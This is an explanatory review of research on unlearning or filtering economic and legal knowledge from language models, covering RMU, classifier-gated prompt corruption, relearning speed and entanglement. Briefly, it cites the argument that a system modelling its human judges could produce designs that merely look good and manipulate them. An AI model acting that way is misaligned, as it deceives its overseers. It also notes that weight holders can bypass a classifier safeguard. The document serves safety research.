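# Removing economic and institutional knowledge from language models: effects on general abilities and speed of relearning

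## What is economic and institutional knowledge, and what would removing it from a model mean?

A large language model is a computer program trained to predict text. By learning to predict an enormous collection of writing, it also learns a great deal about the world the writing describes. Economic and institutional knowledge is the part that concerns markets, firms, money, law, government, organisations and infrastructure, and how they work. Researchers have several ways to remove a subject from a model or to keep the model from learning it. They have tried these methods mostly on medicine, biology and weapons-related science, and rarely on economics or law. Whether the methods also work on economic and institutional knowledge depends on what that knowledge consists of, and it is more varied than a school subject.

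### Three kinds of knowledge

Some economic and institutional knowledge consists of particular facts, such as that Microsoft bought LinkedIn in 2016, that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and that ERCOT runs most of the electricity grid in Texas. These facts could easily have been different, and someone who hadn't learned them couldn't work them out.

General rules, unlike particular facts, cover cases that nobody has written about yet. When a metal becomes scarce, its price goes up and its users look for substitutes. A company can borrow by selling bonds, and then has to pay the bondholders before its shareholders get anything. A grid operator has to keep electricity supply equal to demand from one second to the next, so it pays some power stations to stand by. The economist Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, made much the same distinction between scientific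 knowledge of general rules and knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine or a half-filled cargo ship. He pointed out that when tin runs short, its users economise because the price has risen, and most of them never learn whether a mine closed or somebody found a new use for it. He also thought that much particular knowledge never gets into statistics. A model can learn from text only what somebody has written down, so the particular facts it contains are published ones.

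Ordinary language also contains economic and institutional assumptions, which are easy to overlook. A children's story in which the fox owes the crow a coin assumes that debts exist, that they bind the debtor and that paying ends them. "She was appointed headteacher" implies a post, somebody with the authority to fill it, and powers that she did not have the day before. "They cut off his electricity" implies a supplier, an account and probably an unpaid bill. The philosopher Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, uses the term "status function" for a function that something can perform only because people collectively accept that it has that function. Money and chairmanships are examples. Searle also held that speech acts create all such facts, and a review in The New York Review of Books gives the promise to pay somebody back as a central case. Economics courses mostly pass over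 these assumptions. Searle (2005), in *What is an institution?*, recalled that his teachers at Oxford presented "savings equals investment" in the tone of a law of physics. Deleting every economics textbook from a training collection would remove many general rules but leave the assumptions in ordinary text, such as the children's story.

The kinds of knowledge also differ in how widely they are spread through the training text. Knowledge is concentrated when it appears mainly in a small set of specialist documents, and diffuse when it is spread thinly over many kinds of text. A minor takeover may appear in a dozen news reports and a regulatory filing. The rule about scarcity appears in textbooks, but also in farming news and forum posts about concert tickets. The idea of owing something appears in almost every kind of text.

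There is some evidence that models learn individual facts from separate documents, but learn a procedure from documents that help with many questions. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each of 5 million training documents influenced two models' answers. For factual questions, the influential documents mostly differed from one question to the next and often contained the answer. For simple mathematics problems, the same documents tended to help with many questions of one type by demonstrating the method. The study covered only arithmetic, slopes and linear equations, so applying the result to rules about prices or borrowing is an inference. Models can also learn from very little text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recall that GPT-2, an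 OpenAI model from 2019, picked up basic French from scraps quoted inside English documents.

### Why anyone would want it gone

The case for removal starts with models built for a single domain. A model that designs proteins or checks proofs has no obvious need to understand payroll. *Deep forgetting and unlearning for safely scoped LLMs*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues that a model in high-stakes use should know only what its task requires, because an ability it lacks cannot contribute to an unforeseen failure. The essay *Thoughts on Human Models* argues similarly that a system that can model its human judges can produce designs that look good to them without being good, and is also closer to being able to manipulate them. By extension, a system that does not know how to open an account or hire a contractor would have fewer ways of acting outside its task.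 But the same essay concedes that its running example, designing a mass transit system for a new city, is hard even to specify without some model of the people who will ride it. Economic knowledge is no easier to leave out, since the transit system has fares, a budget, landowners along the route and a power supply. Even a model that designs proteins may need to know that one reagent costs a thousand times as much as another.

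### Training, filtering and unlearning

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each token in a long run of text from the ones before it. Tokens are words or pieces of words. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. For example, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and did not aim to compete with the best models of that size. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller collection of text, usually to make the model follow instructions or do a particular job.

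Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and lower is better. For a text of n tokens it is the average

loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(token | the tokens before it).

A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and one given a probability of one in twenty adds 3.0. Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so researchers often convert them into a compute ratio, the fraction of its training compute that an ordinary model had used when it reached the altered model's loss on a subject. If the altered model predicts economic text only as well as an ordinary one trained with a hundredth of the compute, the ratio is 1/100. Loss is still only a proxy for what a model knows. Rathi and Radford also tested their largest models on multiple-choice and open-ended questions, partly because one of their methods acts directly on the loss, so loss could overstate how well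 that method works.

Filtering means removing or masking text on a subject before or during pretraining, so that the model does not learn from it. O'Brien and colleagues filtered whole documents. They used a list of keywords to flag documents, and in one version of the filter a trained classifier then judged any document that contained two or more of the keywords. Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens. They either let the model see an unwanted token without learning to predict it, or replaced the token with a blank marker. With either method, the developer faces a trade-off that Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Unwanted content often sits inside harmless documents, so a lenient filter lets some of it through and a strict one removes useful text. A keyword list is harder to write for economics than for biology, because "enzyme" is a fairly good sign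 that a text is about biology, while "price", "company" and "owe" appear in texts on almost any subject.

Unlearning starts later, from a finished model, and changes it so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. The simplest methods run ordinary training backwards on the unwanted material while training normally on the rest. They minimise

−(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set),

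where α sets how strongly the procedure protects what is to stay. Other methods work on activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to a prediction. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, pushed the activations on hazardous text away from their old values and held those on harmless text in place. A widely used method of this type, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes them in random directions.

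The forget set is the material to be removed, and the retain set is the material to be kept. The adjacent set is the kept material closest in subject to the forget set, where collateral damage, the loss of abilities that were meant to stay, is most likely. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) divided English Wikipedia this way in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the training tokens, were the forget set. Medicine, chemistry and earth science were the adjacent set, and everything else, including history and society, was the retain set. A test on economic and institutional knowledge would have to remove some of the history and society material, and would need to decide whether a history of the railways belongs in the forget set or the adjacent set. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), who studied requests to stop a model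 reproducing songs and books in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, conclude that the choice of forget set determines both what a model can unlearn and what else gets damaged.

### Absent or only hidden

A model that answers wrongly may lack the knowledge, or may have it and not show it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define absence exactly. Suppose one model is trained in our world, where the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and another in a world where it was founded in 1949, and the date is then unlearned from both. If unlearning removes the fact, nobody could tell from the final weights which world each model came from. In symbols, the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) is zero, where Y is the true answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. The definition works only for questions that are practically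 impossible to guess.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a question, such as which company makes a given product, as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the model scores the right answer higher. The scores can be external, taken from the probabilities the model assigns to its output, or internal, taken from a small classifier that reads its activations. Knowledge is hidden when the internal measure is higher than every external one. In extreme cases, a model ranked the right answer first but never produced it in 1,000 attempts. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) explains how unlearning could produce the same condition. The final stage, which turns internal representations into words, can become insensitive to a subject while the representations stay much the same. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, puts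 most methods that run training backwards in its weakest category, suppressed behaviour.

Researchers disagree about when knowledge has been erased from a model rather than hidden. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased when no prompt, password or trigger brings it back. It therefore classes unlearning as erasure, while acknowledging that light fine-tuning can restore some of the lost knowledge. Under Deeb and Roger's definition, the same model's knowledge may well be only hidden. Any question about relearning needs their stricter definition, because the looser one counts knowledge as erased even if the model can quickly recover it.

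In practice, the best available guide to how a model would behave without some knowledge is a model that never saw the material. Wybitul and colleagues stopped unlearning once the model's loss on biology exceeded, by a small margin, that of a model trained with biology filtered out, because they regarded any further increase as damage rather than forgetting. Even when a fact is absent, a model can often work it out from related facts it has kept, as *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out.

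### Two questions, and what would answer them

The question is whether developers can filter or unlearn economic and institutional knowledge without harming a model's reasoning and language. If they can, the altered model should score at about chance (25% on four-option questions) on questions it could not guess without that knowledge, and its loss on economic text should rise to roughly that of a model that never trained on any. Its scores on reasoning and language should also stay as close to an unaltered model's as the scores of two ordinary training runs are to each other. Some decline on the adjacent set is acceptable, because a model that knows no economics should be worse at economic history. The answer is no if every setting strong enough to lower the forget score also harms reasoning or language, or if nothing lowers it. The failure of a single method is not enough to conclude this,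 because it shows only that the method is poor.

The natural measure of how fast the knowledge comes back is tokens to parity, the amount of further training text that the altered model needs to match the unaltered one on the removed subject. *DETER* (2026), a study of how to make a subject hard to learn later, uses a similar count and tunes the learning rate of the retraining so that a poorly tuned attempt is not mistaken for resistance. Deeb and Roger object that a token count means little without something to compare it with. For an unlearned model, the comparison is a filtered model. If the unlearned model reaches parity on a small fraction of the text that the filtered model needs, the knowledge was still in it and came back unusually fast. If both need about the same amount, relearning was not unusually fast. A filtered model has no hidden knowledge to recover, so the comparison has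 to be with another filtered subject, equally large but less related to what the model kept. Economics would return unusually fast if it took clearly less text than that subject. Filtered models can still copy an answer from a document in the prompt, but this is reading in context and does not count as relearning.

Both questions need a separate answer for each kind of knowledge. Removal is easiest to test for particular facts. Deeb and Roger retrain an unlearned model on some of the removed facts and test it on other removed facts unrelated to those, so any that reappear must have been in the weights all along. This test doesn't work for general rules, because they are connected. A page on why the price of tin rises also teaches a lot about rents and wages. If a model relearns the rules quickly, the knowledge may have still been in its weights, or the rules may just be easy to learn. A correct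 answer on an exam doesn't prove that removal failed either, since the model might have worked out the rule from what it knows about people's wants.

It is unclear how to score the loss of built-in assumptions. If a model no longer understands what the fox owes the crow, the experimenter could count that as success on the forget set or as damage to the model's language ability. An economics exam would not detect the change.

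## What happened when economics and law were unlearned from trained models?

The main direct test of unlearning economics is a multiple-choice exam. In 2024 Li and colleagues, who were mostly concerned with knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks, also removed economics, law and physics from Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model with 7 billion parameters. They then tested it on those subjects and others. Two more groups took up the same task that year. All three lowered the economics score to about chance, but the loss of other knowledge ranged from nothing measurable to well over half. The method with no measurable loss did not change the model's weights.

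### How representation misdirection works

Representation misdirection (RMU) acts on a model's activations and only indirectly on its answers. Zephyr-7B is a stack of 32 layers, and each layer computes new activations for every token from those of the layer below. RMU spoils the activations partway up the stack whenever the text is about the unwanted subject. It goes like this:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model, and pick one layer to work on.
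2. Draw a random direction u, of length 1, and keep it for the whole run.
3. Run forget text through the model. At each token t, measure how far the layer's activations h(t) lie from c·u, the point at distance c along the random direction.
4. Run retain text through both the model and its frozen copy, and measure how far apart their activations are.
5. Adjust the weights of that layer and the two below it so that both distances shrink, then repeat with new text.

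Writing h₀ for the frozen copy's activations, the procedure minimises

forget loss = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the forget tokens

retain loss = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the retain tokens

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss.

In the first version of the WMDP paper, the method was called CUT and derived the direction from keywords for the subject. In the later version, it is called RMU and draws the direction at random. RMU takes little compute. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) ran it for 500 steps of four texts each, with c at 6.5 and α at 1,200, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*.

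Li and colleagues found that enlarging the activations in an early layer makes them hard for later layers to process. Dang and colleagues worked out that if every token of a forget text ends up close to the same point c·u, the upper layers receive nearly the same input whatever the question was, so their output can carry little information about the question. On questions about biology and cybersecurity, the unlearned model did assign lower scores to the tokens it produced than the original model had.

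This differs from never having learned economics, which might leave a model scoring somewhat above 25%, since even a person who hasn't studied the subject can read a question and rule out a silly option. A model that can't process the question will score 25% on easy and hard questions alike. A filtered model would show how large the difference is, but none of the three groups trained one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it because it changes only three layers, and further training can bring the knowledge back.

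### The economics, law and physics exam

The exam comes from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a widely used collection of four-option questions on 57 subjects. The models were meant to fail the questions on high school microeconomics and macroeconomics for economics, professional and international law for law, and three physics subjects for physics. They were meant to retain their knowledge of everything else in MMLU. Li and colleagues checked for unintended losses in closely related subjects, using econometrics for economics, jurisprudence for law, and high school and college mathematics for physics.

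The forget text consisted of paragraphs from openly licensed textbooks, from high school to graduate level, with most equations and exercises removed. The experiment therefore targeted general rules, not particular facts or the assumptions built into ordinary language, and the exam did not test for those either. The retain text was Wikitext, a general collection of Wikipedia articles.

The two versions of the paper report different results. The table gives each score before and after unlearning, in per cent.

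| Removed | Method | Removed subject | Neighbour | Neighbour's above-chance ability lost | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | CUT | 60.2 → 29.0 | 45.6 → 36.8 | 43% | 58.6 → 56.1 |
| Economics | RMU | 60.2 → 27.3 | 45.6 → 41.2 | 21% | 58.6 → 55.0 |
| Law | CUT | 56.7 → 22.9 | 71.3 → 32.4 | 84% | 58.6 → 50.8 |
| Law | RMU | 56.7 → 27.8 | 71.3 → 37.0 | 74% | 58.6 → 54.5 |
| Physics | CUT | 38.8 → 22.2 | 34.6 → 33.5 | 11% | 58.6 → 56.6 |
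| Physics | RMU | 38.8 → 27.0 | 34.6 → 29.2 | 56% | 58.6 → 57.1 |

The fifth column corrects for guessing by counting only the points above 25% as real ability. Econometrics scored 45.6, which is 20.6 points above that level. CUT removed 8.8 of those points, or 43%, and RMU removed 4.4, or 21%. Jurisprudence lost far more, starting 46.3 points above chance and losing 38.9 of them with CUT and 34.3 with RMU.

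The first version's contrast between physics and the social subjects disappears in the later version. In the first, physics seemed to be removed cleanly but economics and law did not, which would fit the idea that social subjects are harder to separate from related subjects than natural science is. In the later version, removing physics with RMU eliminated more than half of the above-chance ability in mathematics, while removing economics eliminated about a fifth of that in econometrics. Only the damage to jurisprudence is large in both versions.

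The econometrics drops are also small in absolute terms. On MMLU's 114 econometrics questions, Zephyr-7B went from 52 right answers to 42 with CUT and 47 with RMU. A net change of five questions is too small to support much of a conclusion. In jurisprudence, the model went from 77 right answers out of 108 to 35 with CUT and 40 with RMU, and those drops are too large to attribute to chance.

Econometrics may also be an easy related subject to preserve when unlearning economics, because its exam questions are mostly about regression and other statistics. They resemble an economics textbook less than jurisprudence questions resemble a law textbook. Accounting, management, marketing and business ethics would have made a fuller test, but the paper doesn't report separate scores for them.

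The retain loss does not specifically protect subjects close to the one being removed. Li and colleagues point out that using Wikitext as the retain set does not specify exactly what the procedure should keep. When they removed biosecurity knowledge with CUT, the virology score fell from 52.4 to 22.9, while the college biology score fell only from 65.3 to 64.6.

Putting neighbouring text into the retain set, the obvious remedy, works badly. Li and colleagues got better results with retain text that was unlike the forget text and so did not teach the unwanted subject back to the model. Dang and colleagues tried subject-specific retain sets for biology and cybersecurity with a variant of RMU. At most layers, the method removed almost no knowledge. At the two layers where the biology score fell below 30, the overall MMLU score also fell to about 30. They attribute these results to overlap between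 the retain and forget sets. For biology, about a fifth of the single words and 5.5% of the word pairs in the retain set also occurred in the forget set. A retain set of accounting and management texts would presumably overlap with economics textbooks too, though none of these studies measured it.

### Why MMLU is a poor measure of general ability here

The overall MMLU score fell by 2.5 points when CUT removed economics. Part of this drop was intended, because the total includes the economics questions. The test has 14,042 questions, 628 of them in the two economics subjects (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*). Larger counts in other papers, such as 15,908, also include questions that MMLU sets aside for practice and tuning.

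If every question counts equally, economics makes up 4.5% of the total, and a fall of 31.2 points on it lowers the overall score by 1.4 points. So a little over half of the 2.5-point fall was the intended effect. The remaining 1.1 points, spread over the other 13,414 questions, come to an average loss of 1.2 points on each subject that should have stayed. The same sum for all six runs gives:

| Removed | Method | Fall in MMLU | Part due to the forgotten questions | Average fall on all other questions |
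|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | CUT | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Economics | RMU | 3.6 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Law | CUT | 7.8 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Law | RMU | 4.1 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Physics | CUT | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Physics | RMU | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

By this calculation, the later method did more damage to the rest of the exam when it removed economics than when it removed law or physics, even though it did little damage to econometrics. Other subjects must have been damaged, and these may have been economic and institutional ones, which make up much of MMLU. Besides the 628 economics questions, the test has 1,534 on professional law, 282 on accounting, 234 on marketing, 121 on international law, 114 on econometrics, 108 on jurisprudence, 103 on management, and 100 each on business ethics and US foreign policy. These add up to 3,324, or 24% of the exam. The true figure is higher because this count leaves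 out subjects such as high school government and politics.

The published totals fit both a fall confined to this group of subjects and an even fall across all subjects. An average drop of 11 points on the group's 2,696 questions that were not on the forget list would account for all of the unexplained fall with RMU, and would mean the model's knowledge of chemistry or philosophy was untouched. An even fall would mean the damage was general.

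The make-up of MMLU matters even more when the goal is to remove all economic and institutional knowledge. Suppose a method did this perfectly, lowering Zephyr-7B's accuracy to 25% on all 3,324 MMLU questions on these subjects and harming nothing else. If the model had been about as good at these questions as at the rest, its MMLU score would fall by 8 points, from 58.6 to below 51. An experimenter who used MMLU to measure general ability would record a serious loss. A method that kept the score at 58.6 would have failed to remove anything. To measure general ability, experimenters have to leave these subjects out of the score and report the most closely related ones separately.

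MMLU is also a poor measure of language ability. In the biology and cybersecurity experiments, Li and colleagues compared RMU with older unlearning methods and added MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation graded by GPT-4. One older method, SCRUB, lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score only from 58.1 to 51.2, but its MT-Bench score fell from 7.33 to 1.43, so a model can apparently lose most of its ability to converse and still answer many multiple-choice questions correctly. RMU did much better, with scores of 57.1 on MMLU and 7.10 on MT-Bench. For economics, law and physics, however, they report only multiple-choice scores, so we can only infer from the biology and cybersecurity results that a model could still converse after unlearning economics this way.

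### Changing the layer

RMU is applied at a chosen layer, so a poor choice of layer could explain poor results. Dang and colleagues found that the original method works at early layers but mostly fails from about layer 11 upwards, where the activations are already longer than the fixed target length c and the forget loss stops falling. Their Adaptive RMU replaces c with a multiple (five, in their main runs) of the length of the original model's activations on the same text. They applied it to Zephyr-7B at every layer from 3 to 31, using the textbook paragraphs from the WMDP paper. The table gives the scores on economics and on the MMLU subjects that the model was meant to retain.

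| Layer | Economics | Retained | Layer | Economics | Retained | Layer | Economics | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 58.9 | 12 | 42.1 | 52.9 | 22 | 42.8 | 39.6 |
| 3 | 57.0 | 58.0 | 13 | 45.5 | 55.2 | 23 | 43.4 | 47.4 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 57.3 | 14 | 34.8 | 46.0 | 24 | 42.8 | 52.0 |
| 5 | 22.8 | 39.3 | 15 | 44.5 | 54.8 | 25 | 48.4 | 58.1 |
| 6 | 23.4 | 45.2 | 16 | 58.3 | 56.8 | 26 | 57.2 | 58.9 |
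| 7 | 27.0 | 39.4 | 17 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 27 | 58.7 | 58.9 |
| 8 | 28.8 | 35.2 | 18 | 36.0 | 47.8 | 28 | 50.0 | 56.4 |
| 9 | 27.0 | 36.0 | 19 | 54.4 | 57.7 | 29 | 58.2 | 59.0 |
| 10 | 34.6 | 44.8 | 20 | 26.0 | 36.2 | 30 | 58.9 | 59.1 |
| 11 | 24.6 | 35.2 | 21 | 21.4 | 30.3 | 31 | 57.8 | 59.0 |

At every layer where unlearning produced a low economics score, it also damaged the retained subjects. The economics score fell below 30 at eight layers. Layer 6 had the least damage of these, but the retained subjects still lost 40% of their above-chance ability there, and at layer 21 they lost 84%. At the ten layers where the retained subjects stayed within two points of their starting score, the economics score never fell below 45.7. From layer 26 upwards, the procedure hardly changed the economics score, except at layer 28, where it dipped to 50.0.

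Economics can be removed with much less damage to the model than this table shows. The earlier RMU runs, on the same model with the same forget text, lowered the economics score to 27.3 with MMLU still at 55.0. So most of the damage here comes from the method or its settings. Dang and colleagues carried their settings over from biology and cybersecurity without retuning them.

Even so, unlearning biology and cybersecurity did much less damage to other knowledge. At layer 7, the adaptive method lowered the biology score from 63.7 to 23.7 and the cybersecurity score from 43.5 to 26.5, while MMLU fell by only 3 points. At the same layer and with the same settings, unlearning the exam subjects lowered the score on the retained subjects by 19.5 points. Textbook prose about markets or contracts may resemble general text more closely than virology papers do, so settings strong enough to remove biology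 knowledge would also damage general knowledge when applied to economics or law.

The damage to the retained subjects may come partly or wholly from removing law. The paper gives one retained score per layer for economics, law and physics together, and doesn't say which unlearned model it belongs to. At layer 22, the retained subjects lost a larger share of their ability than economics did, while law fell to 24.2. That would make little sense if the retained score came from the economics run.

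### Recognising economics without removing it

Liu and colleagues got results that looked perfect on the same exam without changing the model. They put a small classifier in front of it that decides whether each prompt is about the forbidden subject. If so, the system adds noise to one number in each of the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input, and the model answers a garbled question. Other prompts go through unchanged. To choose the strength of the noise, they tried slightly more and slightly less on 100 made-up questions and kept moving towards whichever setting brought the model's score closer to guessing.

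With this in place, Zephyr-7B's economics score fell from 58.1 to 20.6, while its econometrics score stayed at 47.4. Its law score fell from 45.0 to 24.5, and its jurisprudence score stayed at 74.1. Liu and colleagues also tried telling the model that it knew nothing about the subject and should answer wrongly. This had no useful effect. The economics score rose slightly to 61.5, and the jurisprudence score fell by 7.4 points.

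The classifier's training data started from only 10 economics questions in MMLU's practice set, which a language model expanded into a larger synthetic collection. On the test, the classifier caught all 628 economics questions and wrongly flagged 2 of the 833 questions on business ethics, econometrics, management, marketing and accounting. Both of those were accounting questions. An early version had learned to rely only on the line at the start of each prompt that named the subject. After another research group noticed this, Liu and colleagues removed the line from the training data.

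Law was harder for the classifier, which missed 10 of 1,655 law questions and wrongly flagged 8 of the 108 on jurisprudence. These false flags seem inconsistent with the unchanged jurisprudence score, since garbling eight questions should have reduced the number of right answers by about four. The scores may come from a different version of the classifier.

These errors match some of the damage from RMU. When RMU removed law, above-chance ability fell by three quarters in jurisprudence, which the classifier sometimes mistook for law. It fell by a fifth in econometrics, which the classifier never mistook for economics. Mathematics is an exception, since RMU harmed it a good deal even though the classifier mistook only 2 of its 370 questions for physics.

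The classifiers separated subjects less clearly outside the exam. On 25,724 questions from other benchmarks, many of them about everyday situations, the economics classifier flagged 0.2% to 2.3% and the law classifier 0.1% to 8.7%, depending on the threshold. This problem would be likely if knowledge of economics and law is diffuse, though the physics classifier also flagged up to 7.2%.

The classifier recognises economics questions but leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the knowledge is still there. Liu and colleagues say that anyone who holds the weights can bypass the classifier, and they recommend the method only for models that users reach through a company's servers. They call their goal "weak unlearning", meaning that the outputs should match those of a model without the knowledge, even if the weights still contain it. Even on a company's servers, a classifier trained on exam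 questions offers little protection when a task uses economics without looking like an economics question. For example, a request to plan a wedding on a small budget involves prices, deposits and contracts, but it doesn't resemble anything in high school macroeconomics.

The result shows that text about economics, as a school subject, is easy to tell apart from other text. RMU's trouble with econometrics and jurisprudence has more to do with how the model stores and uses what it has learned, since difficulty in delimiting the subject can't explain it.

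### Unlearning economics papers, and unlearning mathematics

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, tested a much wider range of abilities than the exam studies did. They wanted to know what each part of a training collection contributes. Retraining a large model without each part would cost too much, so they unlearned the parts one at a time from Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. Their 48 targets included economics papers and quantitative finance papers from an archive of scientific preprints. After each removal, they ran 31 benchmarks of reasoning, reading, coding, general knowledge and other skills.

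The method, GRACE, runs training in reverse on the target text, so that the model gets worse at predicting it. Whenever the model also gets worse at predicting a held-out sample of other text, GRACE pauses the unlearning, trains normally on other material until the model predicts the sample as well as before, then resumes. To decide when to stop, the experimenters cut the target text into short random fragments and shuffle them, which is meant to keep the subject's vocabulary but destroy its meaning. They consider unlearning complete once the model predicts the real text as badly as the original model predicts the shuffled version.

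Unlearning caused broad harm for only three of the targets: books, the code-sharing site GitHub, and scripts in the Shell programming language. The paper defines broad harm as an above-average decline in more than 70% of the abilities. Unlearning economics or quantitative finance papers did not cause broad harm. This is some of the most direct evidence that a model can lose economics text without a general collapse, though research papers cover only a narrow and rather mathematical part of economic knowledge. The books surely contain more about wages, debts and inheritance than the economics papers do, and unlearning the books caused above-average declines in 16 abilities.

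Zhao and colleagues also correlated the changes across 19 abilities for every pair of targets. Economics papers correlate at 0.98 with quantitative finance and 0.96 with statistics, and the group concludes that such collections can partly stand in for one another in training. That conclusion is too generous, because economics correlates about as highly with computer science (0.97), electrical engineering (0.96) and physics (0.95). These collections are all academic papers from the same archive, and pushing a model away from any of them may cause the same pattern of harm. Economics papers correlate at only 0.56 with books and at −0.10 with Wikipedia. Correlation also ignores the size of the harm, so two removals correlate perfectly even if one does ten times the damage of the other in the same places.

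Unlearning another subject can also damage economics. In a separate check of the method, the group unlearned Wikipedia's mathematics articles and measured perplexity on nine subjects. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a value of 5.5 corresponds to the average uncertainty of choosing between 5.5 equally likely tokens. Perplexity rose from 5.60 to 28.14 on mathematics and from 5.51 to 6.66 on economics. The loss on economics rose by 0.19, about an eighth of the rise on mathematics. It rose by 0.66 on physics, 0.35 on chemistry, 0.21 on biology, 0.14 on psychology, 0.11 on history, 0.08 on law and 0.02 on linguistics.

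Zhao and colleagues count economics among the subjects that suffered and psychology among those that did not, but their scores of 0.19 and 0.14 are too close to support a sharp distinction. The order of the subjects is more informative than the cut-off, since damage was roughly smaller in subjects further from mathematics. This damage occurred even though the procedure kept restoring the model's performance on general text. Physics perplexity nearly doubled while the general sample recovered. An average over a broad retain set can therefore look good while the subjects closest to the removed one get much worse, just as the MMLU total did when removing law also damaged jurisprudence.

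## Why does removing one subject damage others?

A model that unlearned mathematics articles also became much worse at predicting text about physics. The usual explanation is entanglement, the degree to which two bodies of knowledge share representations or parameters inside a model. Articles on mathematics and physics both contain equations, and training adjusts many of the same parameters to predict both. Changing those parameters to remove knowledge of mathematics therefore changes the predictions about physics too.

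### How the damage spreads

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, work this out for linear regression, about the simplest model in which it happens. Each item is a list of numbers x, the model is a list of weights θ, and its prediction is the dot product θ·x. To unlearn an item x_f whose right answer is y_f, gradient ascent moves the weights in the direction that increases the squared error:

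new θ = θ + 2η (θ·x_f − y_f) x_f,

where η is the step size. The prediction for some other item x_q, which was supposed to stay, then changes by

2η (θ·x_f − y_f) (x_q·x_f).

Only the last factor, the overlap between the two items, depends on x_q. If the overlap is zero, the kept item is unaffected. Dolgova and Stich prove that the extra squared error on a kept item, compared with a model retrained without the forgotten one, grows roughly with the square of the overlap. For items scaled to length 1, an overlap of 0.8 therefore does about 64 times as much damage as an overlap of 0.1.

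The usual remedy is to keep training on the retain set while unlearning. Dolgova and Stich analyse this for a related method that gives the forgotten items random labels. Training on the whole retain set restores performance on the retained examples, but not necessarily on new questions that resemble the forgotten ones. By analogy, a model could still predict the accounting text in its retain set perfectly well but fail a new accounting question. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) derives a condition under which no single unlearning step can produce enough forgetting without harming performance on the retain set. This condition is harder to avoid when more forgetting is required, and damage is certain when the forget and retain sets are identical.

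The damage follows the same pattern in large language models, even though they are not linear. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) used 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, drawn from ten topics, and unlearned them one at a time. With plain gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the removed passages, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic and 2.4-fold on the other nine topics. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the passages fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points respectively, so the other nine topics lost almost a third as much as the target. Plain gradient ascent is unusually destructive because it has no retain term. Two gentler methods caused much smaller changes, but in the same order.

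Su and colleagues could also predict much of the damage before unlearning anything. They trained simple statistical models on features of the texts, such as the average distance between the two sets and how much vocabulary they share. For gradient ascent on Llama, the best statistical model explained about 80% of the variation in damage on topics left out of its training data. The same method could give a first estimate of the damage from unlearning economics before anyone does it.

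Similarity also matters for single facts. *GONE* (2026) finds a 10% gap in answer probability after unlearning between the retained facts most and least similar to the forgotten ones. *RA²* (2026) describes a subtler failure, in which a model still answers ordinary questions well but becomes unreliable when a harmless question mentions something from the removed subject. This should happen only occasionally after removing biology but more often after removing economics, because a large share of ordinary requests involve prices, employers or contracts.

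### Measuring entanglement

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, proposed the measure that later studies call the Variance Entanglement Score. It starts from embeddings, here meaning the list of numbers that a model computes for each example near its last layer. With R for the retain set, S for the forget set and φ for an embedding, the score is

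ES = [ average of ‖φ − μ_R‖² over R + average of ‖φ − μ_S‖² over S ] ÷ ½ [ ‖μ_R − μ‖² + ‖μ_S − μ‖² ].

Here μ_R and μ_S are the average embeddings of the two sets, and μ is the average over both sets combined. The numerator measures how widely each set spreads around its own centre, and the denominator measures how far apart the centres are. A high score means the sets are broad compared with the gap between them.

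Suppose each embedding is a single number. Two retained texts sit at 1 and 3, and two texts to be forgotten sit at 7 and 9. The centres are 2 and 8, and the overall average is 5. Each set has an average squared spread of 1, so the score's numerator is 1 + 1 = 2. The denominator is ½(9 + 9) = 9, so the score is 2/9, or 0.22. If the texts to be forgotten sit at 3 and 5 instead, their spread is still 1, but the centres are 2 and 4 and the overall average is 3. The denominator falls to ½(1 + 1) = 1, and the score rises to 2.

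The score has no natural scale. If the retain set is much larger than the forget set, the overall average is very close to the retain centre, and the same two clouds of points get about half the score they would get with sets of equal size. Scores are therefore best used to compare models or methods on the same texts.

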